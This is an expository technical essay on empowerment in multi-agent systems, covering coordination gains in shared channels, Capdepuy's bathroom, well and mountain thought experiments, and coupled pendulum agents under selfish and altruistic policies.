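Suppose a shared signal leaves both agents free to toss their coins two thirds of the time, makes both choose 0 a sixth of the time, and makes both choose 1 the remaining sixth. All three sums are then equally likely, and the pair achieves the full 1.585 bits. But the agents contribute their own information only when they are free, so their contribution is two thirds of 1.5 bits, or 1 bit. The other 0.585 bits are only information about the signal. Compared with independent tosses, the total rises by 0.085 bits, while the agents' own contribution falls by half a bit. Other signals reduce this contribution by less, but none can raise it above 1.5 bits.

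This is the paper's most important result about cooperation. A common signal can change how two separate agents divide their control, as in the XOR gate, but it cannot increase the total. The paper's finding that coordination increases capacity holds only if one credits the pair with everything that reaches the environment, including the instructions the pair was following.

That way of counting is fair in two cases. One is a single agent with two actuators, such as a robot with two arms. The model is the same, except that C is now the robot's own decision, so there is no reason to subtract it. Capdepuy also concludes that one agent can do more by coordinating its actuators, although coordination with another agent does not increase the agents' separate contributions. Van der Heiden and colleagues similarly describe their joint empowerment as the empowerment of the group if one regards it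 as a single organism.

The other case is a signal that depends on what the agents intend to do. The facilitator in Noorzad and colleagues' theorem hears from both senders before they transmit, so its instructions carry some information about their messages and help to deliver them. *On the Power of Cooperation* (2014) shows that the gain depends on who knows the messages. The total rises by at most the number of bits exchanged if the senders talk to each other directly, but when a helper knows both messages in full, the gain in some channels grows faster than any polynomial function of the number of bits the helper sends.

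This is because the calculation doesn't count the bits needed to tell the helper both messages. In the paper's channel, most pairs of signals interfere with each other. A sender would have to know the other's whole message to avoid a bad pair, but a helper that knows both messages can find a good pair and direct the senders to it with a short hint. Two agents in a simulated world usually have no such helper, so they would have to tell each other their intentions. Under the limit for direct exchange, they would gain at most as many bits as they exchange.

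### Is there a limit to the gain?

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv also looked for the largest possible effect of coordination. They took channels with two actions for each agent and four outcomes, and allowed only probabilities that were multiples of a quarter. There are 35 ways to spread such probabilities over four outcomes, and each of the four pairs of actions can have any of them, so there are 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, channels. For each channel they considered, they computed both capacities and the coordination that the joint capacity required.

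In none of them was the joint capacity more than twice the independent one. For the totalistic channel it was exactly twice, at 1 bit against 0.5. Searches with other numbers of actions and outcomes found no exception either, and the paper suggests that coordination can at most double the capacity. As a parallel, it cites Thomas's 1987 proof that feedback from the receiver, which also gives senders something in common, can at most double the capacity of a channel with Gaussian noise. Thomas conjectured that the same limit holds more widely. Capdepuy says in the thesis that he could not prove his own version.

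That claim is false in general, and it fails for a slightly larger totalistic channel. Suppose each agent has three actions, and R is the common action if they match and one of the three values at random if they do not. Agents that always match achieve log2 3 = 1.585 bits. Independent agents do best if both ignore the same action and choose between the other two with equal probability, which gives them about 0.69 bits, so coordinated agents achieve about 2.3 times as much.

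The gain from coordination keeps growing as the agents get more actions. Independent agents rarely match if they use many actions, and they can convey little if they use few. Their capacity in this kind of channel stays below 2.1 bits however many actions there are, while coordinated agents with 1,024 actions each achieve 10 bits.

Seshadri and colleagues use a different construction to prove that the gap has no upper limit. It is based on games in which two players answer questions without communicating. Each player feeds a question and an answer into the channel. If the answers satisfy the rules of the game, both questions come out intact. Otherwise, the output is random. Players who can coordinate fully always win, so their questions always get through. Seshadri and colleagues then design a game that players without communication nearly always lose.

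The doubling limit may still hold for agents with only two actions each. The survey covered this case most thoroughly, but it sampled only a coarse grid, which doesn't prove the limit. The large gains all come from channels in which only a few combinations of actions work. Whether coordination matters much therefore depends on how often mismatched actions fail in a given world, and neither random nor engineered channels are a good guide to that.

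### Two agents on a line

The paper's only spatial example puts two agents on a row of tiles and lets them move simultaneously for one step. They cannot share a tile. A move into the other agent fails if that agent stays or is moving the opposite way. If both head for the same empty tile, a coin toss decides which gets it. The agents start next to each other or with one or two tiles between them, and they know the distance. In one version they can only move left or right, and in another they can also stay.

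| Starting position | Left or right only: both capacities (bits) | With "stay": independent capacity (bits) | With "stay": joint capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching | 2 | 2.5 | 2.58 |
| One tile apart | 2 | 2.92 | 3 |
| Two tiles apart | 2 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

When each agent has two moves, coordination never adds to their joint control, even when the agents touch and can collide. The four pairs of moves (left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right) lead to four different arrangements, including the one where the agents collide and both stay where they started. Anyone who sees the arrangement can work out both moves, so the channel is non-interfering.

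The "stay" action changes the class of the channel because it makes some results ambiguous. Two touching agents now have nine combinations of actions, and four of these leave both agents in place: both stay, one pushes against the other while the other stays (two combinations), or both push against each other. The nine combinations therefore produce only six arrangements, and the joint capacity is log2 6, or 2.58 bits.

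Independent agents can reach all six arrangements, but not equally often. Their best strategy is for each to step away from the other agent half the time, stay a quarter of the time and push a quarter of the time. Two arrangements then occur a quarter of the time each and the other four an eighth of the time each, which gives 2.5 bits. As with the sum of two binary actions, coordination only evens out the frequencies.

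When one tile separates the agents, eight of the nine combinations of moves each lead to a different arrangement. In the ninth, both agents try to move to the tile between them, and the result is random. A coordinated pair never uses that combination and achieves log2 8 = 3 bits. Independent agents can rule it out only if one of them gives up a move entirely, so they use it less often and accept some noise, which leaves them at 2.92 bits.

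Both gains are around 0.08 bits, or about 3% of the total. Touching agents would gain 0.67 bits by starting two tiles apart, compared with 0.08 bits by coordinating. At that distance they cannot affect each other within one step, so all nine combinations lead to different arrangements and the pair has log2 9 = 3.17 bits without coordination. Unlike the blind agents on the ring, these agents know their positions and sense everything, so they have no use for each other as landmarks.

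Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv nevertheless predict spontaneous coordination from these capacities, because coordination raises the rates at which agents can act on the world. They add that the agents could instead move to places where they do not interfere with each other, if such places exist. The results also may not carry over to environments with memory, partial sensing or more than two agents, they note.

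The capacities alone do not support the prediction. In a single step without memory, an agent's empowerment depends on the channel and on what the other agent does. The agent's own choice of action does not affect it, as Capdepuy notes in the thesis. An agent that holds still in the XOR gate gives its partner one bit of control without gaining or losing any itself, so a selfish maximiser has no reason to prefer or avoid taking turns. Whether agents would keep taking turns once they had started is a further problem.

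The agents on the line do have a selfish reason to prefer some positions to others. As on the ring, an agent next to a partner that stays put has only 1 bit of empowerment. It has 1.17 bits when it is one tile away from a partner moving towards it, and the full 1.58 bits at two tiles, whatever the partner does. An agent that could choose where to stand before the next move would therefore do best to back away, and could do so without a signal from the other agent. It has that choice only if the result of one move lasts until the next.

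## Changing a shared environment: selfish agents that obstruct or help each other

In a world with memory, an agent's action can change both its own later empowerment and its neighbour's. In his thesis, Capdepuy illustrates this shared control with two thought experiments. In each, two agents take turns, see the full state of the world, and choose between two actions.

### The bathroom and the well

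In the bathroom problem, agents A and B stand in front of a room that holds only one agent at a time. Each agent can stay where it is or move into or out of the room.

In the well problem, the agents stand in front of a well that holds only one of them. An agent outside can stay where it is or, if the well is empty, climb in. An agent inside cannot get out by itself, and the agent outside can either pull it out or leave it in the well.

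| State | Bathroom: A (bits) | Bathroom: B (bits) | Well: A (bits) | Well: B (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A inside | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B inside | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both problems, the agents' combined empowerment is highest, at 2 bits, when both are outside. In the bathroom problem, A has 1 bit whether the room is empty or A is in it, so entering brings no immediate gain. Capdepuy's reason for entering is that B may take an empty room and leave A with nothing, whereas A keeps its bit inside the room whatever B does. If B enters an empty room on one turn in ten, A can expect 0.9 bits at its next turn by waiting outside and 1 bit by going in. The same applies to B, so whichever agent moves first takes the room. Capdepuy concludes that selfish maximisation leads to competition here.

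That conclusion requires A to consider what B will do next. A greedy agent that compares only the one-step empowerment of the next states is indifferent between staying out and going in. A would also be indifferent if it were certain that B would never enter. Both agents staying outside for good is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is fragile, because an agent loses nothing by entering, and the slightest doubt that the other will stay out makes entering the better choice.

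In the well problem, neither agent wants to be in the well, and both are content when it is empty. Capdepuy calls this environment collaborative because the agents prefer the same state. Selfishness is enough to keep both agents from climbing in but, as Capdepuy points out, it gives neither an incentive to rescue the other. If B is in the well, pulling it out would give B a full bit of empowerment but leave A with the same 1 bit it already had.

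The well holds only one agent, so A cannot fall in while B is there and does not need B free to help it out.

### Helping over more than one step

Capdepuy considers only one step, but the two-step case is easy to work out from the rules if B does nothing. Suppose B is in the well. A can leave B there for both steps, pull B out and stop, or pull B out and then climb in itself. These lead to three different states, so A has log2 3 = 1.58 bits of empowerment. If the well is empty, A can only end up outside or inside, so it has 1 bit. A greedy agent with a two-step horizon would lose 0.58 bits by rescuing B, so it leaves B in the well, whereas an agent with a one-step horizon has no preference.

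A can pull B out but cannot put B back, so A loses an option by rescuing B. The resulting difference in A's empowerment remains at every longer horizon, because no further states exist. It also remains in any larger, finite, deterministic world where B stays passive, A can wait, and a rescue is irreversible. With a long enough horizon, A can reach every state before the rescue that it could reach afterwards, since it can begin by rescuing B, and it can also reach the state in which B is still in the well.

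Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that agents have more reason to help each other when they maximise empowerment over long horizons. Their agents can suffer damage and die, so they need to keep their options open for a long time. Other agents can widen those options by pooling resources and information, so an agent that gives up some empowerment now may have more later. If it expects to depend on others in the long run, it also has a reason to protect their ability to act. Christov-Moore and colleagues outline a way to study this but do not test it.

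In the earlier study that the paper cites as most relevant to care, agents that could observe a partner's condition did not help unless that condition was part of their own drive. Making it part of the drive changes the agents' objective, not their horizon.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also expect agents with long horizons to be cautious about irreversible actions. In the well problem, this caution keeps B trapped. Their argument for helping applies better to worlds where waiting does harm. Suppose B will die if A leaves it in the well for one more turn, and its body will then block the well permanently. Neither of A's actions would have any effect after that, so A would have 0 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit after a rescue. Even a selfish agent with a one-step horizon would pull B out.

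The calculation for the well also assumes that B never does anything for A in return. An agent that expects a response may behave quite differently when it looks further ahead. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) simulates agents that repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. These agents do not maximise empowerment, and their objective already gives some weight to the partner's outcomes. They plan by active inference, which scores possible actions by how well the expected outcomes fit an agent's preferences and how much uncertainty the actions resolve. When an agent planned two moves ahead instead of one, its cooperation rate rose from 0.470 to 0.947 and its average payoff from 2.373 to 2.928. The paper attributes this effect to the agent's predictions of how its partner will respond.

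### An environment that each agent wants in a different state

Capdepuy then let two agents act at the same time in an environment with memory, so that they both shared control and interfered with each other. The environment has two states, and each agent sees the current state and chooses 0 or 1. In the competitive version, agent A has most of the control in one state (A's state), and agent B has most of it in the other. The table gives the probability that the next state is A's.

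| Current state | Both play 0 | A plays 0, B plays 1 | A plays 1, B plays 0 | Both play 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's state | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| B's state | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In A's state, A's choice changes the probability by 0.4 or 0.6, while B's changes it by only 0.1. In B's state it is the other way round.

A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Capdepuy scored every pair of policies on a grid by each agent's average one-step empowerment in the long run, weighting each state by the share of time that the environment spends in it. An agent's own choice affects its empowerment here, unlike in an environment without memory, because the agent's policy influences how often it is in the state where it has control.

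He found a single Nash equilibrium, in which A always plays 1 and B always plays 0. Each agent holds on to its own state and pushes to leave the other's. The environment spends half the time in each state, and an agent has 0.119 bits in its own state and 0.010 in the other's, so its average is

$$0.5 \times 0.119 + 0.5 \times 0.010 \approx 0.064 \text{ bits.}$$

Capdepuy reports this as about 0.06 bits and gives the best outcome that both agents could have together as about 0.15 bits each.

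The transition probabilities show that to get it, each agent would have to stop resisting in the other's state, so B would play 1 in A's state and A would play 0 in B's state. If each agent keeps holding its own state, the four combinations of yielding and resisting give the following averages, with A's first.

| | B yields in A's state | B resists in A's state |
|---|---|---|
| A yields in B's state | 0.144, 0.144 | 0.053, 0.171 |
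| A resists in B's state | 0.171, 0.053 | 0.064, 0.064 |

These values form a prisoner's dilemma, as in the invented example of two agents that either hold back or spread out over a small territory. If B yields, A can raise its empowerment from 0.144 to 0.171 bits by resisting. If B resists, A can raise its empowerment from 0.053 to 0.064 bits by resisting too. The same holds for B.

In Capdepuy's competitive scenario, the two agents' combined empowerment averages 0.29 bits when both yield and 0.13 when both resist. Mutual resistance more than halves the total, which does not fit Capdepuy's description of the scenario as close to a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

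Most of this loss is a side effect. When B resists in A's state, the probability of leaving that state rises from 0.2 to 0.3, which gives B more time in its own state. But it also makes the result of A's actions less certain. A can now set the probability of keeping its state only to 0.3 or 0.7, rather than 0.2 or 0.8, and its empowerment there falls from 0.28 to 0.12 bits. When both agents resist, their gains in time cancel out, but both still lose some control.

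An agent's policy in this model depends only on the current state of the environment, not on how the other agent behaved earlier, so A cannot punish B for resisting or reward it for yielding. Whether such responses could make yielding stable is a separate question about when agents can safely give up options.

The amount of coordination is a poor measure of how much the agents cooperate. At the equilibrium, where both agents resist, each repeats one action, so their coordination, I(A;B), is zero. If both yield, they both play 1 in A's state and both play 0 in B's state, which gives a full bit of coordination. This difference depends entirely on how the actions are labelled. Swapping only the labels 0 and 1 for both agents in B's state would reverse it. Agents that resist would then switch actions with every change of state and have a full bit of coordination, while agents that yield would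 always play 1 and have none. Capdepuy similarly warns that a small change in the channel could make his equilibrium a coordinated one without making the environment any less competitive.

### An environment that both agents want in the same state

In the collaborative version, both agents have high empowerment in one state and low empowerment in the other. The next table gives the probability that the environment will be in the high-empowerment state.

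| Actions (A, B) | Now in the high state | Now in the low state |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

In the high state, the agents always leave if they choose different actions and probably stay if they choose the same one. Each agent therefore has a lot of influence over whether they stay. It has 0.62 bits of influence in the high state if its partner plays 0 there, and 0.32 bits if its partner plays 1. In the low state, it has none if its partner plays 0 and 0.07 bits if its partner plays 1.

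Capdepuy found four equilibria, at 0.16, 0.23, 0.44 and 0.50 bits per agent. He describes the behaviour behind the best one. The behaviour behind the others can be worked out from the transition probabilities, as can the share of time spent in the high state.

| Both play in the high state | Both play in the low state | Time in the high state | Coordination (bits) | Empowerment per agent (bits) |
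|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80% | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 71% | 0 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 62% | 0 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.16 |

For example, agents that always play 0 are in the high state five sevenths of the time and have 0.62 bits there, for an average of 0.44 bits. The agents are most coordinated in the worst equilibrium. They also need 0.72 bits of coordination in the best one, but Capdepuy notes that this again depends on the labels. If 1, 1 were the best pair of actions in both states, the agents could reach the maximum without coordination.

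He concludes from this scenario that when agents prefer the same state, selfish maximisation should generally be able to reach the best outcome. The best outcome is an equilibrium, so selfish agents that reach it have no reason to leave. But the analysis doesn't show that they would reach it, because there are three other equilibria and one of them is hard to escape.

Suppose both agents always play 1 and average 0.23 bits of empowerment each. They would do better by playing 0 in the high state, but only if both switched at once. If A switched alone, every visit to the high state would end after one step and A's average would fall to 0.18 bits, so neither agent has a selfish reason to switch first.

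A bad habit in the low state is easier to correct. If both agents play 0 there, A can switch to 1 without losing empowerment, since the probability of reaching the high state is 0.5 either way. B then gains by switching too, because that raises the probability to 0.8. These switches can raise empowerment from 0.44 to 0.50 bits, or from 0.16 to 0.23. But the agents cannot get from 0.23 to 0.44 or 0.50 by changing one at a time unless at least one change lowers the empowerment of the agent making it. Two agents may therefore remain at less than half the empowerment they could have, even though they want the same state.

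Salge and colleagues divide the outcomes of selfish maximisation into those like zero-sum games, those where everyone ends up with high empowerment, and more intricate ones that resemble Nash equilibria, but they note that nobody has yet worked out a formal classification. The two channels suggest that such a classification would have to separate the agents' interests from the outcome they reach. A large joint gain was possible in the competitive channel even though the agents' preferences were opposed, while shared preferences did not guarantee such a gain in the collaborative channel.

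### Two agents on a mountain

Capdepuy also simulated a less abstract case, in which two agents climb a mountain with levels from 0 (the ground) to 5 (the top). The environment's state is the pair of the agents' heights, so there are 36 states. Each agent has eight actions: stay, climb one level, descend by one to five levels, or help the other agent climb. An agent can help only when it is one level above the other.

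| Attempt | Chance of rising one level | Chance of falling one level |
|---|---|---|
| Staying at the same level | 0 | 0.2 |
| Climbing without help | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Climbing with help | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The top is the most empowered place because an agent there can descend directly to any other level. Its own moves give it about 2.5 bits of empowerment, calculated from these probabilities. An agent on the ground has only about 0.05 bits, because only climbing can change its height and a climb succeeds one time in ten. Capdepuy measured about the same value per agent for agents that act at random, which suggests that they hardly ever leave the ground. If a partner one level up is ready to help, the agent on the ground has about 0.5 bits before it moves.

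Above the ground, an agent on its own loses a fifth of a level per step on average, whether it stays put or tries to climb, while a helped climb gains two fifths. An agent can help its partner up only to its own level, so the higher agent always has to climb to the next level unaided. According to Capdepuy, the best way up is for one agent to climb a level, help the other up to it, and then climb again. If one slips, the other can pull it back.

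There were too many possible policies to work out every payoff, as he had done for the two-state channels, so he used simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes to a solution and occasionally accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. He again scored policies by one-step empowerment averaged over the long run. He ran a selfish search, which changed the two policies alternately, each to raise its own agent's empowerment, and another search, which changed both policies at once to raise the sum of the two agents' empowerment.

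The selfish search never settled and kept cycling through different solutions. Capdepuy gives two typical ones: 0.66 bits of empowerment per agent with no coordination, and 1.10 bits per agent with 0.34 bits of coordination. The search for the highest sum usually converged on a solution with 1.55 bits per agent and 1.38 bits of coordination.

Both agents thus did better under the shared objective than in either of these selfish solutions. But a summed objective does not always benefit everyone. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), an assistant that maximised the summed empowerment of a user and a bystander raised the bystander's reward but lowered the user's, compared with an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment.

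### Why the selfish search failed

Capdepuy offers two possible explanations and does not decide between them. Simulated annealing explores only some of the possible policies, so it may have missed good selfish solutions. Alternatively, an agent that maximises one-step empowerment may not look far enough ahead to anticipate that it needs to help its partner.

The short horizon is a plausible obstacle at first sight, because an agent that helps has to wait to be helped in return. After A pulls B up to its own level, B can help A only once B is above A, either because B climbs or because A slips. The exchange takes at least three steps, so a measure computed one step ahead from A's position does not include it.

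But Capdepuy's scoring of the policies already accounts for the delay. A policy that brings an agent closer to the top in the long run scores higher, even though the empowerment at each level covers only one step. The search for the highest sum used the same one-step measure and found a solution where each agent had 1.55 bits, so the measure does reflect the benefit of mutual help. The horizon might still change which behaviour a selfish agent prefers, but short-sightedness alone cannot explain why the selfish search did worse.

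A third explanation is that the selfish search changed only one agent's policy at a time. If neither agent helps, neither has much to gain by starting to help alone. The pair would then be like the agents with 0.23 bits in the collaborative channel, who could improve only by switching together. Selfish agents could also leave a good solution after finding it. Once B helps reliably, A might do better by using its own turns to climb and leaving all the helping to B. B would then have less reason to keep helping, which could explain why the search went round in a cycle.

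One way to distinguish these explanations would be to start from the 1.55-bit solution and check whether either agent could gain by changing its policy alone. If neither could, the solution would be an equilibrium that the selfish search had failed to find. If either could, selfish agents would abandon it however thoroughly they searched.

Dynamic programming can replace simulated annealing in this test. While B's policy stays fixed, A's one-step empowerment in each of the 36 states is the same whatever policy A follows, so finding A's best policy is an ordinary planning problem with an exact solution. Solving it exactly at every turn would also show whether the cycling came from the search method or from the agents' incentives.

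An experimenter could test the effect of the horizon by using the exact method to compute empowerment over three or more steps. Three steps give only 512 action sequences per state, so the calculation would be small. The calculation would have to include B's expected responses, because an agent that treats its partner as passive cannot foresee any help in return. If selfish agents helped each other only at the longer horizon, this would support Capdepuy's second explanation.

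A longer horizon might also weaken the motive to climb. Salge and colleagues point out that if an agent in a maze can get from any square to any other within its horizon, every square has the same empowerment, so the agent has no reason to prefer one. On the mountain, random slips would stop an agent from reliably reaching any level it chose, but its starting level would still matter less as the horizon grew.

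In 2010, Capdepuy left longer planning horizons to future research. In 2026, Shah and colleagues still listed the planning horizon among the factors whose effect on groups of empowerment maximisers has yet to be worked out.

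## Physically linked agents: dominance, cooperation and relative strength

The two-state channels and the mountain have so few states that Capdepuy could compute an agent's empowerment in each of them. A swinging pendulum has infinitely many states, and an agent that controls one can apply forces of any size instead of choosing from a short list. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023), Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues developed a way to approximate a single agent's empowerment in such systems. They left open whether several agents, each trying to empower itself, would cooperate or conflict. In 2026, Shah and colleagues, including Tiomkin, Nemenman and Polani, extended the method to several agents and tried it on two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon.

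### The empowerment of one pendulum

The single-agent method starts from what the pendulum would do if the agent did nothing. It then asks how far a small push at each moment would move the pendulum off that path by the end of the horizon. These sensitivities form a matrix F, and for small pushes the total effect is just a weighted sum:

$$\Delta x = F a + \text{noise}.$$

Here a is the list of pushes and Δx is the resulting change in the final state. Each entry of F is the immediate effect of one push multiplied by how much the later steps magnify or shrink it.

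This turns the pendulum into a linear channel with Gaussian noise, whose capacity can be computed with a long-established method. The approximation requires the hypothetical pushes to be weak, so the method sets a low limit on their combined strength, called their power. It also requires some sensor noise, because an agent that could detect arbitrarily small differences would have infinite empowerment.

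In this approximation, empowerment is highest where small pushes have large effects, which for a pendulum is the upright position. If a frictionless pendulum one metre long is hanging down, a push that changes its angular velocity by 0.01 radians per second changes its angle 1.3 seconds later by about 0.003 radians. If the pendulum is balanced upright, the same push changes the angle by about 0.09 radians over the same time, because gravity amplifies the deviation.

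Tiomkin and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum that started from the hanging position, with a torque limit of 1 newton-metre and a horizon of half a second. Following the greedy rule, the agent applied full torque for about 13 seconds until the pendulum reached the top, then used very small torques to keep it there. The agent had no reward for being upright, and it never planned the whole swing, which took 26 times as long as its horizon.

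### Treating the other agent as noise

If a tendon joins two pendulums, each agent's pushes can move both. Shah and colleagues therefore divide the sensitivity matrix into blocks. For two agents,

$$\begin{pmatrix} \Delta y_1 \\ \Delta y_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} F_{11} & F_{12} \\ F_{21} & F_{22} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} a_1 \\ a_2 \end{pmatrix} + \text{noise},$$

where y₁ and y₂ are what the two agents sense. The blocks F₁₁ and F₂₂ contain each agent's effect on its own sensor. F₁₂ contains the effect of agent 2's pushes on agent 1's sensor, and F₂₁ the reverse. Without the tendon, both cross-effects would be zero and each agent would be back in the single-agent case.

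Each agent has its own sensor, which the other agent's pushes disturb. Engineers call this an interference channel. It differs from the multiple-access channel that Capdepuy and his co-authors used for discrete actions, where both agents act on one outcome that both can see.

Agent 1 doesn't know what agent 2 will do, so the method counts all of agent 2's possible pushes as extra noise. The total noise in agent n's channel is

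$$Z_n = N_n + \sum_{m \neq n} F_{nm} Q_m F_{nm}^{T}.$$

N_n is the ordinary noise. Q_m is the covariance matrix of agent m's possible actions, which describes how widely its pushes vary and how pushes at different moments vary together. Agent n's empowerment is then

$$E_n = \max_{Q_n} \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 \frac{\det(Z_n + F_{nn} Q_n F_{nn}^{T})}{\det Z_n},$$

where the total variance of the agent's pushes may not exceed its power budget P_n.

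If an agent senses only one number, the formula reduces to

$$E_n = \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\text{variance due to its own possible actions}}{\text{variance due to noise}}\right).$$

Suppose an agent's possible actions produce 15 times as much variance in its sensor as the ordinary noise does. Its empowerment is then ½ log2(1 + 15), or 2 bits. If a second agent's possible actions add noise with four times the variance of the ordinary noise, the ratio falls from 15 to 3, and the first agent's empowerment falls to 1 bit.

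The formulas come from research on radio links that share a frequency band. *The MIMO Iterative Waterfilling Algorithm* (Scutari, Palomar and Barbarossa, 2008) also treats interference as noise, so that each link can work without central control or coordination. A more elaborate receiver could decode the other signals and subtract them. Similarly, an empowerment maximiser could perceive the other agent's pushes and allow for them. The agent in the example would then regain its 2 bits, so the method in effect assumes that agents cannot observe or predict each other's actions.

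### Water-filling

To find its empowerment, each agent has to work out the best way to divide its power budget among the independent ways a long sequence of pushes can affect the sensor. Engineers call these directions, and the agent may have more influence in some than in others. The best division resembles water poured into a container with an uneven floor, where the height of the floor in each direction is the noise relative to the agent's influence there. The water settles at a common level, so the directions with the least relative noise receive the most power, and those where the floor rises above the water receive none.

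For example, if the floor heights are 1, 2 and 5 and the budget is 3, the water rises to 3. This puts 2 units in the lowest direction, 1 in the next and none in the third, and the agent's empowerment is 1.08 bits. If another agent adds 2 units of noise to the lowest direction, the heights become 3, 2 and 5. The water then rises to 4, the best division of the budget becomes 1, 2 and 0, and empowerment drops to 0.71 bits.

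But when one agent shifts its budget, it changes the noise for the other, which may then gain by shifting its own. Iterative water-filling repeats the calculation for each agent until no agent changes its allocation, and the result is a Nash equilibrium.

Scutari and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium always exists. If the interference is small enough, there is only one, and the agents reach it even if some update rarely or use outdated information. When two agents each have at least as many actions as sensor readings, as agents with long horizons usually do, the interference is small enough if the product of their cross-effects is below 1. Each cross-effect is measured relative to the affected agent's own influence. With fewer actions than readings, the known condition is stricter and also depends on the budgets and the noise.

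Wang (2025), in *Convergence of Iterative Water-Filling in Multi-User Non-Cooperative Power Control*, which Shah and colleagues cite, describes a case with two users and two directions. Each user has a budget of 10, and the background noise in each direction is 1. If every unit that one user puts into a direction adds 0.1 units of noise for the other, iterative water-filling settles within a few rounds, but with strong interference it may never settle.

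To see why, let every unit add 2 units of noise instead, and let both agents start by putting 6 units into the first direction and 4 into the second. Each finds the first direction noisier and moves to a 3–7 split. Now the second is noisier, so both move to 9–1, then to 0–10, and from then on both alternate between 10–0 and 0–10. If they take turns instead, one ends up putting its whole budget into the first direction and the other puts its whole budget into the second. Which agent gets which direction depends on the starting point.

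The method could also give two quite different empowerment values for the same situation, depending on how the computation runs. In the example with strong interference, each agent has 1.73 bits when they use separate directions, but an even split by both agents is also an equilibrium, and there each has only 0.54 bits. Wang notes that agents can dampen the jumping by moving only part of the way towards the best response in each round. That may help the procedure settle, but it does not make the equilibrium unique.

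These difficulties do not arise with the pendulums, because each agent senses only one number, its own angle. The only useful direction is the pattern of pushes that moves this angle most, so each agent puts its whole budget there however much noise the other adds. Water-filling finishes after one round, and the equilibrium is unique even with a very stiff tendon. The same is true of the flocks in the paper, where each agent senses only its heading.

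Neither pendulum agent has to adjust its hypothetical actions to the other's, so the Nash equilibrium in this experiment involves no strategic interaction. Any dominance or cooperation has to come from the agents' actual moves, which they choose by the greedy rule.

### Two selfish agents and a tendon

Each agent applied torque only at its own hinge, and the tendon connected the tips of the two pendulums. Shah and colleagues varied each agent's maximum torque separately, which let them compare equal and unequal pairs. The horizon was 1.3 seconds, in steps of 0.01 seconds.

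All four possible outcomes occurred: only the left pendulum was up, only the right, both or neither. When one agent was much stronger than the other, it usually brought its own pendulum upright and held it there, while the tendon kept the weaker agent's pendulum down. When the two were about equally strong, the result could be both pendulums upright or neither. No agent with a maximum torque below about 0.5, in the simulation's units, got its pendulum up under selfish control.

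A pendulum counts as "up" at any angle within 1 radian (about 57 degrees) of the vertical. One that leans at 50 degrees and is held there by the tendon would count the same as one that its agent balances at the top, although small pushes affect the leaning pendulum much less.

The stronger agent seeks the position where its own pushes have the most effect, and it holds its neighbour down only as a side effect, through the tendon that connects them. Nothing in either agent's objective includes the other pendulum, so their interaction is an example of shared control in Capdepuy's sense.

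When both pendulums were upright, both agents had high empowerment, but each generally had less than the dominant agent in a very unequal pair. The noise formula suggests this is because an upright pendulum responds more strongly to its agent's pushes than a hanging one does, so more of their effect reaches the other pendulum through the tendon. The tendon also makes each upright pendulum harder to move independently.

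Part of the difference could come from how empowerment is calculated. Tiomkin and colleagues found that a single agent needs only very small torques once its pendulum is balanced. Two agents that have both reached the top may likewise disturb each other very little in practice. But the formula reduces each agent's empowerment to account for the full range of pushes the other could make within its power budget, so an agent's empowerment can be low even when its partner hardly moves.

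Counting what the neighbour could do is consistent with how empowerment treats the agent itself. But the formula assumes that the neighbour's pushes vary at random in the way that would maximise the neighbour's own empowerment. A neighbour that tried to disrupt the agent could do more damage, and one that kept still or moved predictably would do less. An agent that learned its partner was steady would therefore assign the outcome with both pendulums upright a higher empowerment than the published values.

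### One agent helps the other

Shah and colleagues then gave the right-hand agent the altruistic policy, meant to help the left agent, which remained selfish.

The left pendulum now reached the upright position over a much larger range of torques, including cases where the left agent was too weak to get there when both agents were selfish. The more torque the right agent had, the less the left agent needed to reach a state of high empowerment.

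The helper computes how strongly the left agent's pushes would affect the left pendulum in each state the helper could bring about next, and picks the state where that influence is greatest. The influence is greatest when the left pendulum is upright, so the helper uses its own hinge and the tendon to move the pair in that direction, without any instruction to lift anything. A strong right-hand agent therefore keeps the left pendulum down if it is selfish and helps it up if it is altruistic.

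The comparison also shows that selfish agents miss a physically possible outcome. The pendulums, the tendon, the torque limits and the left agent's behavioural rule are the same under both policies. For some pairs of torques, the two agents could get the left pendulum upright but don't when each pursues its own empowerment. Getting it upright is a gain for the left agent, but the range of torques over which the left pendulum rises doesn't show what the right agent loses by helping, so the experiment can't settle whether the pair as a whole is better off.

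### Cooperation or compatible self-interest

Shah and colleagues call the outcome with both pendulums upright cooperative. If both agents end up with more empowerment than they started with, it meets the standard that Capdepuy and colleagues used in 2007. But two agents can both gain without cooperating, just as two people can each climb a separate ladder.

The agents have no way to cooperate deliberately. When an agent compares its options, it assumes that its partner applies no torque. The sensitivities it uses also describe how both pendulums would move if neither agent acted for the next 1.3 seconds. If the partner's pendulum leans slightly, the calculation treats it as about to fall, even if the partner has been correcting its balance. The agent can observe the actual state again at the next step, so a wrong forecast need not lead to a bad move. But it cannot expect help, return a favour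 or hold back in the hope that its partner will do the same.

The lower empowerment in the cooperative outcome does not show that each agent gives something up for the other, because the agents with the highest empowerment are much stronger than their partners. An agent that is only as strong as its partner may be unable to hold its partner down. If so, it never had a dominant position to give up, and "both upright" is a stand-off between equals.

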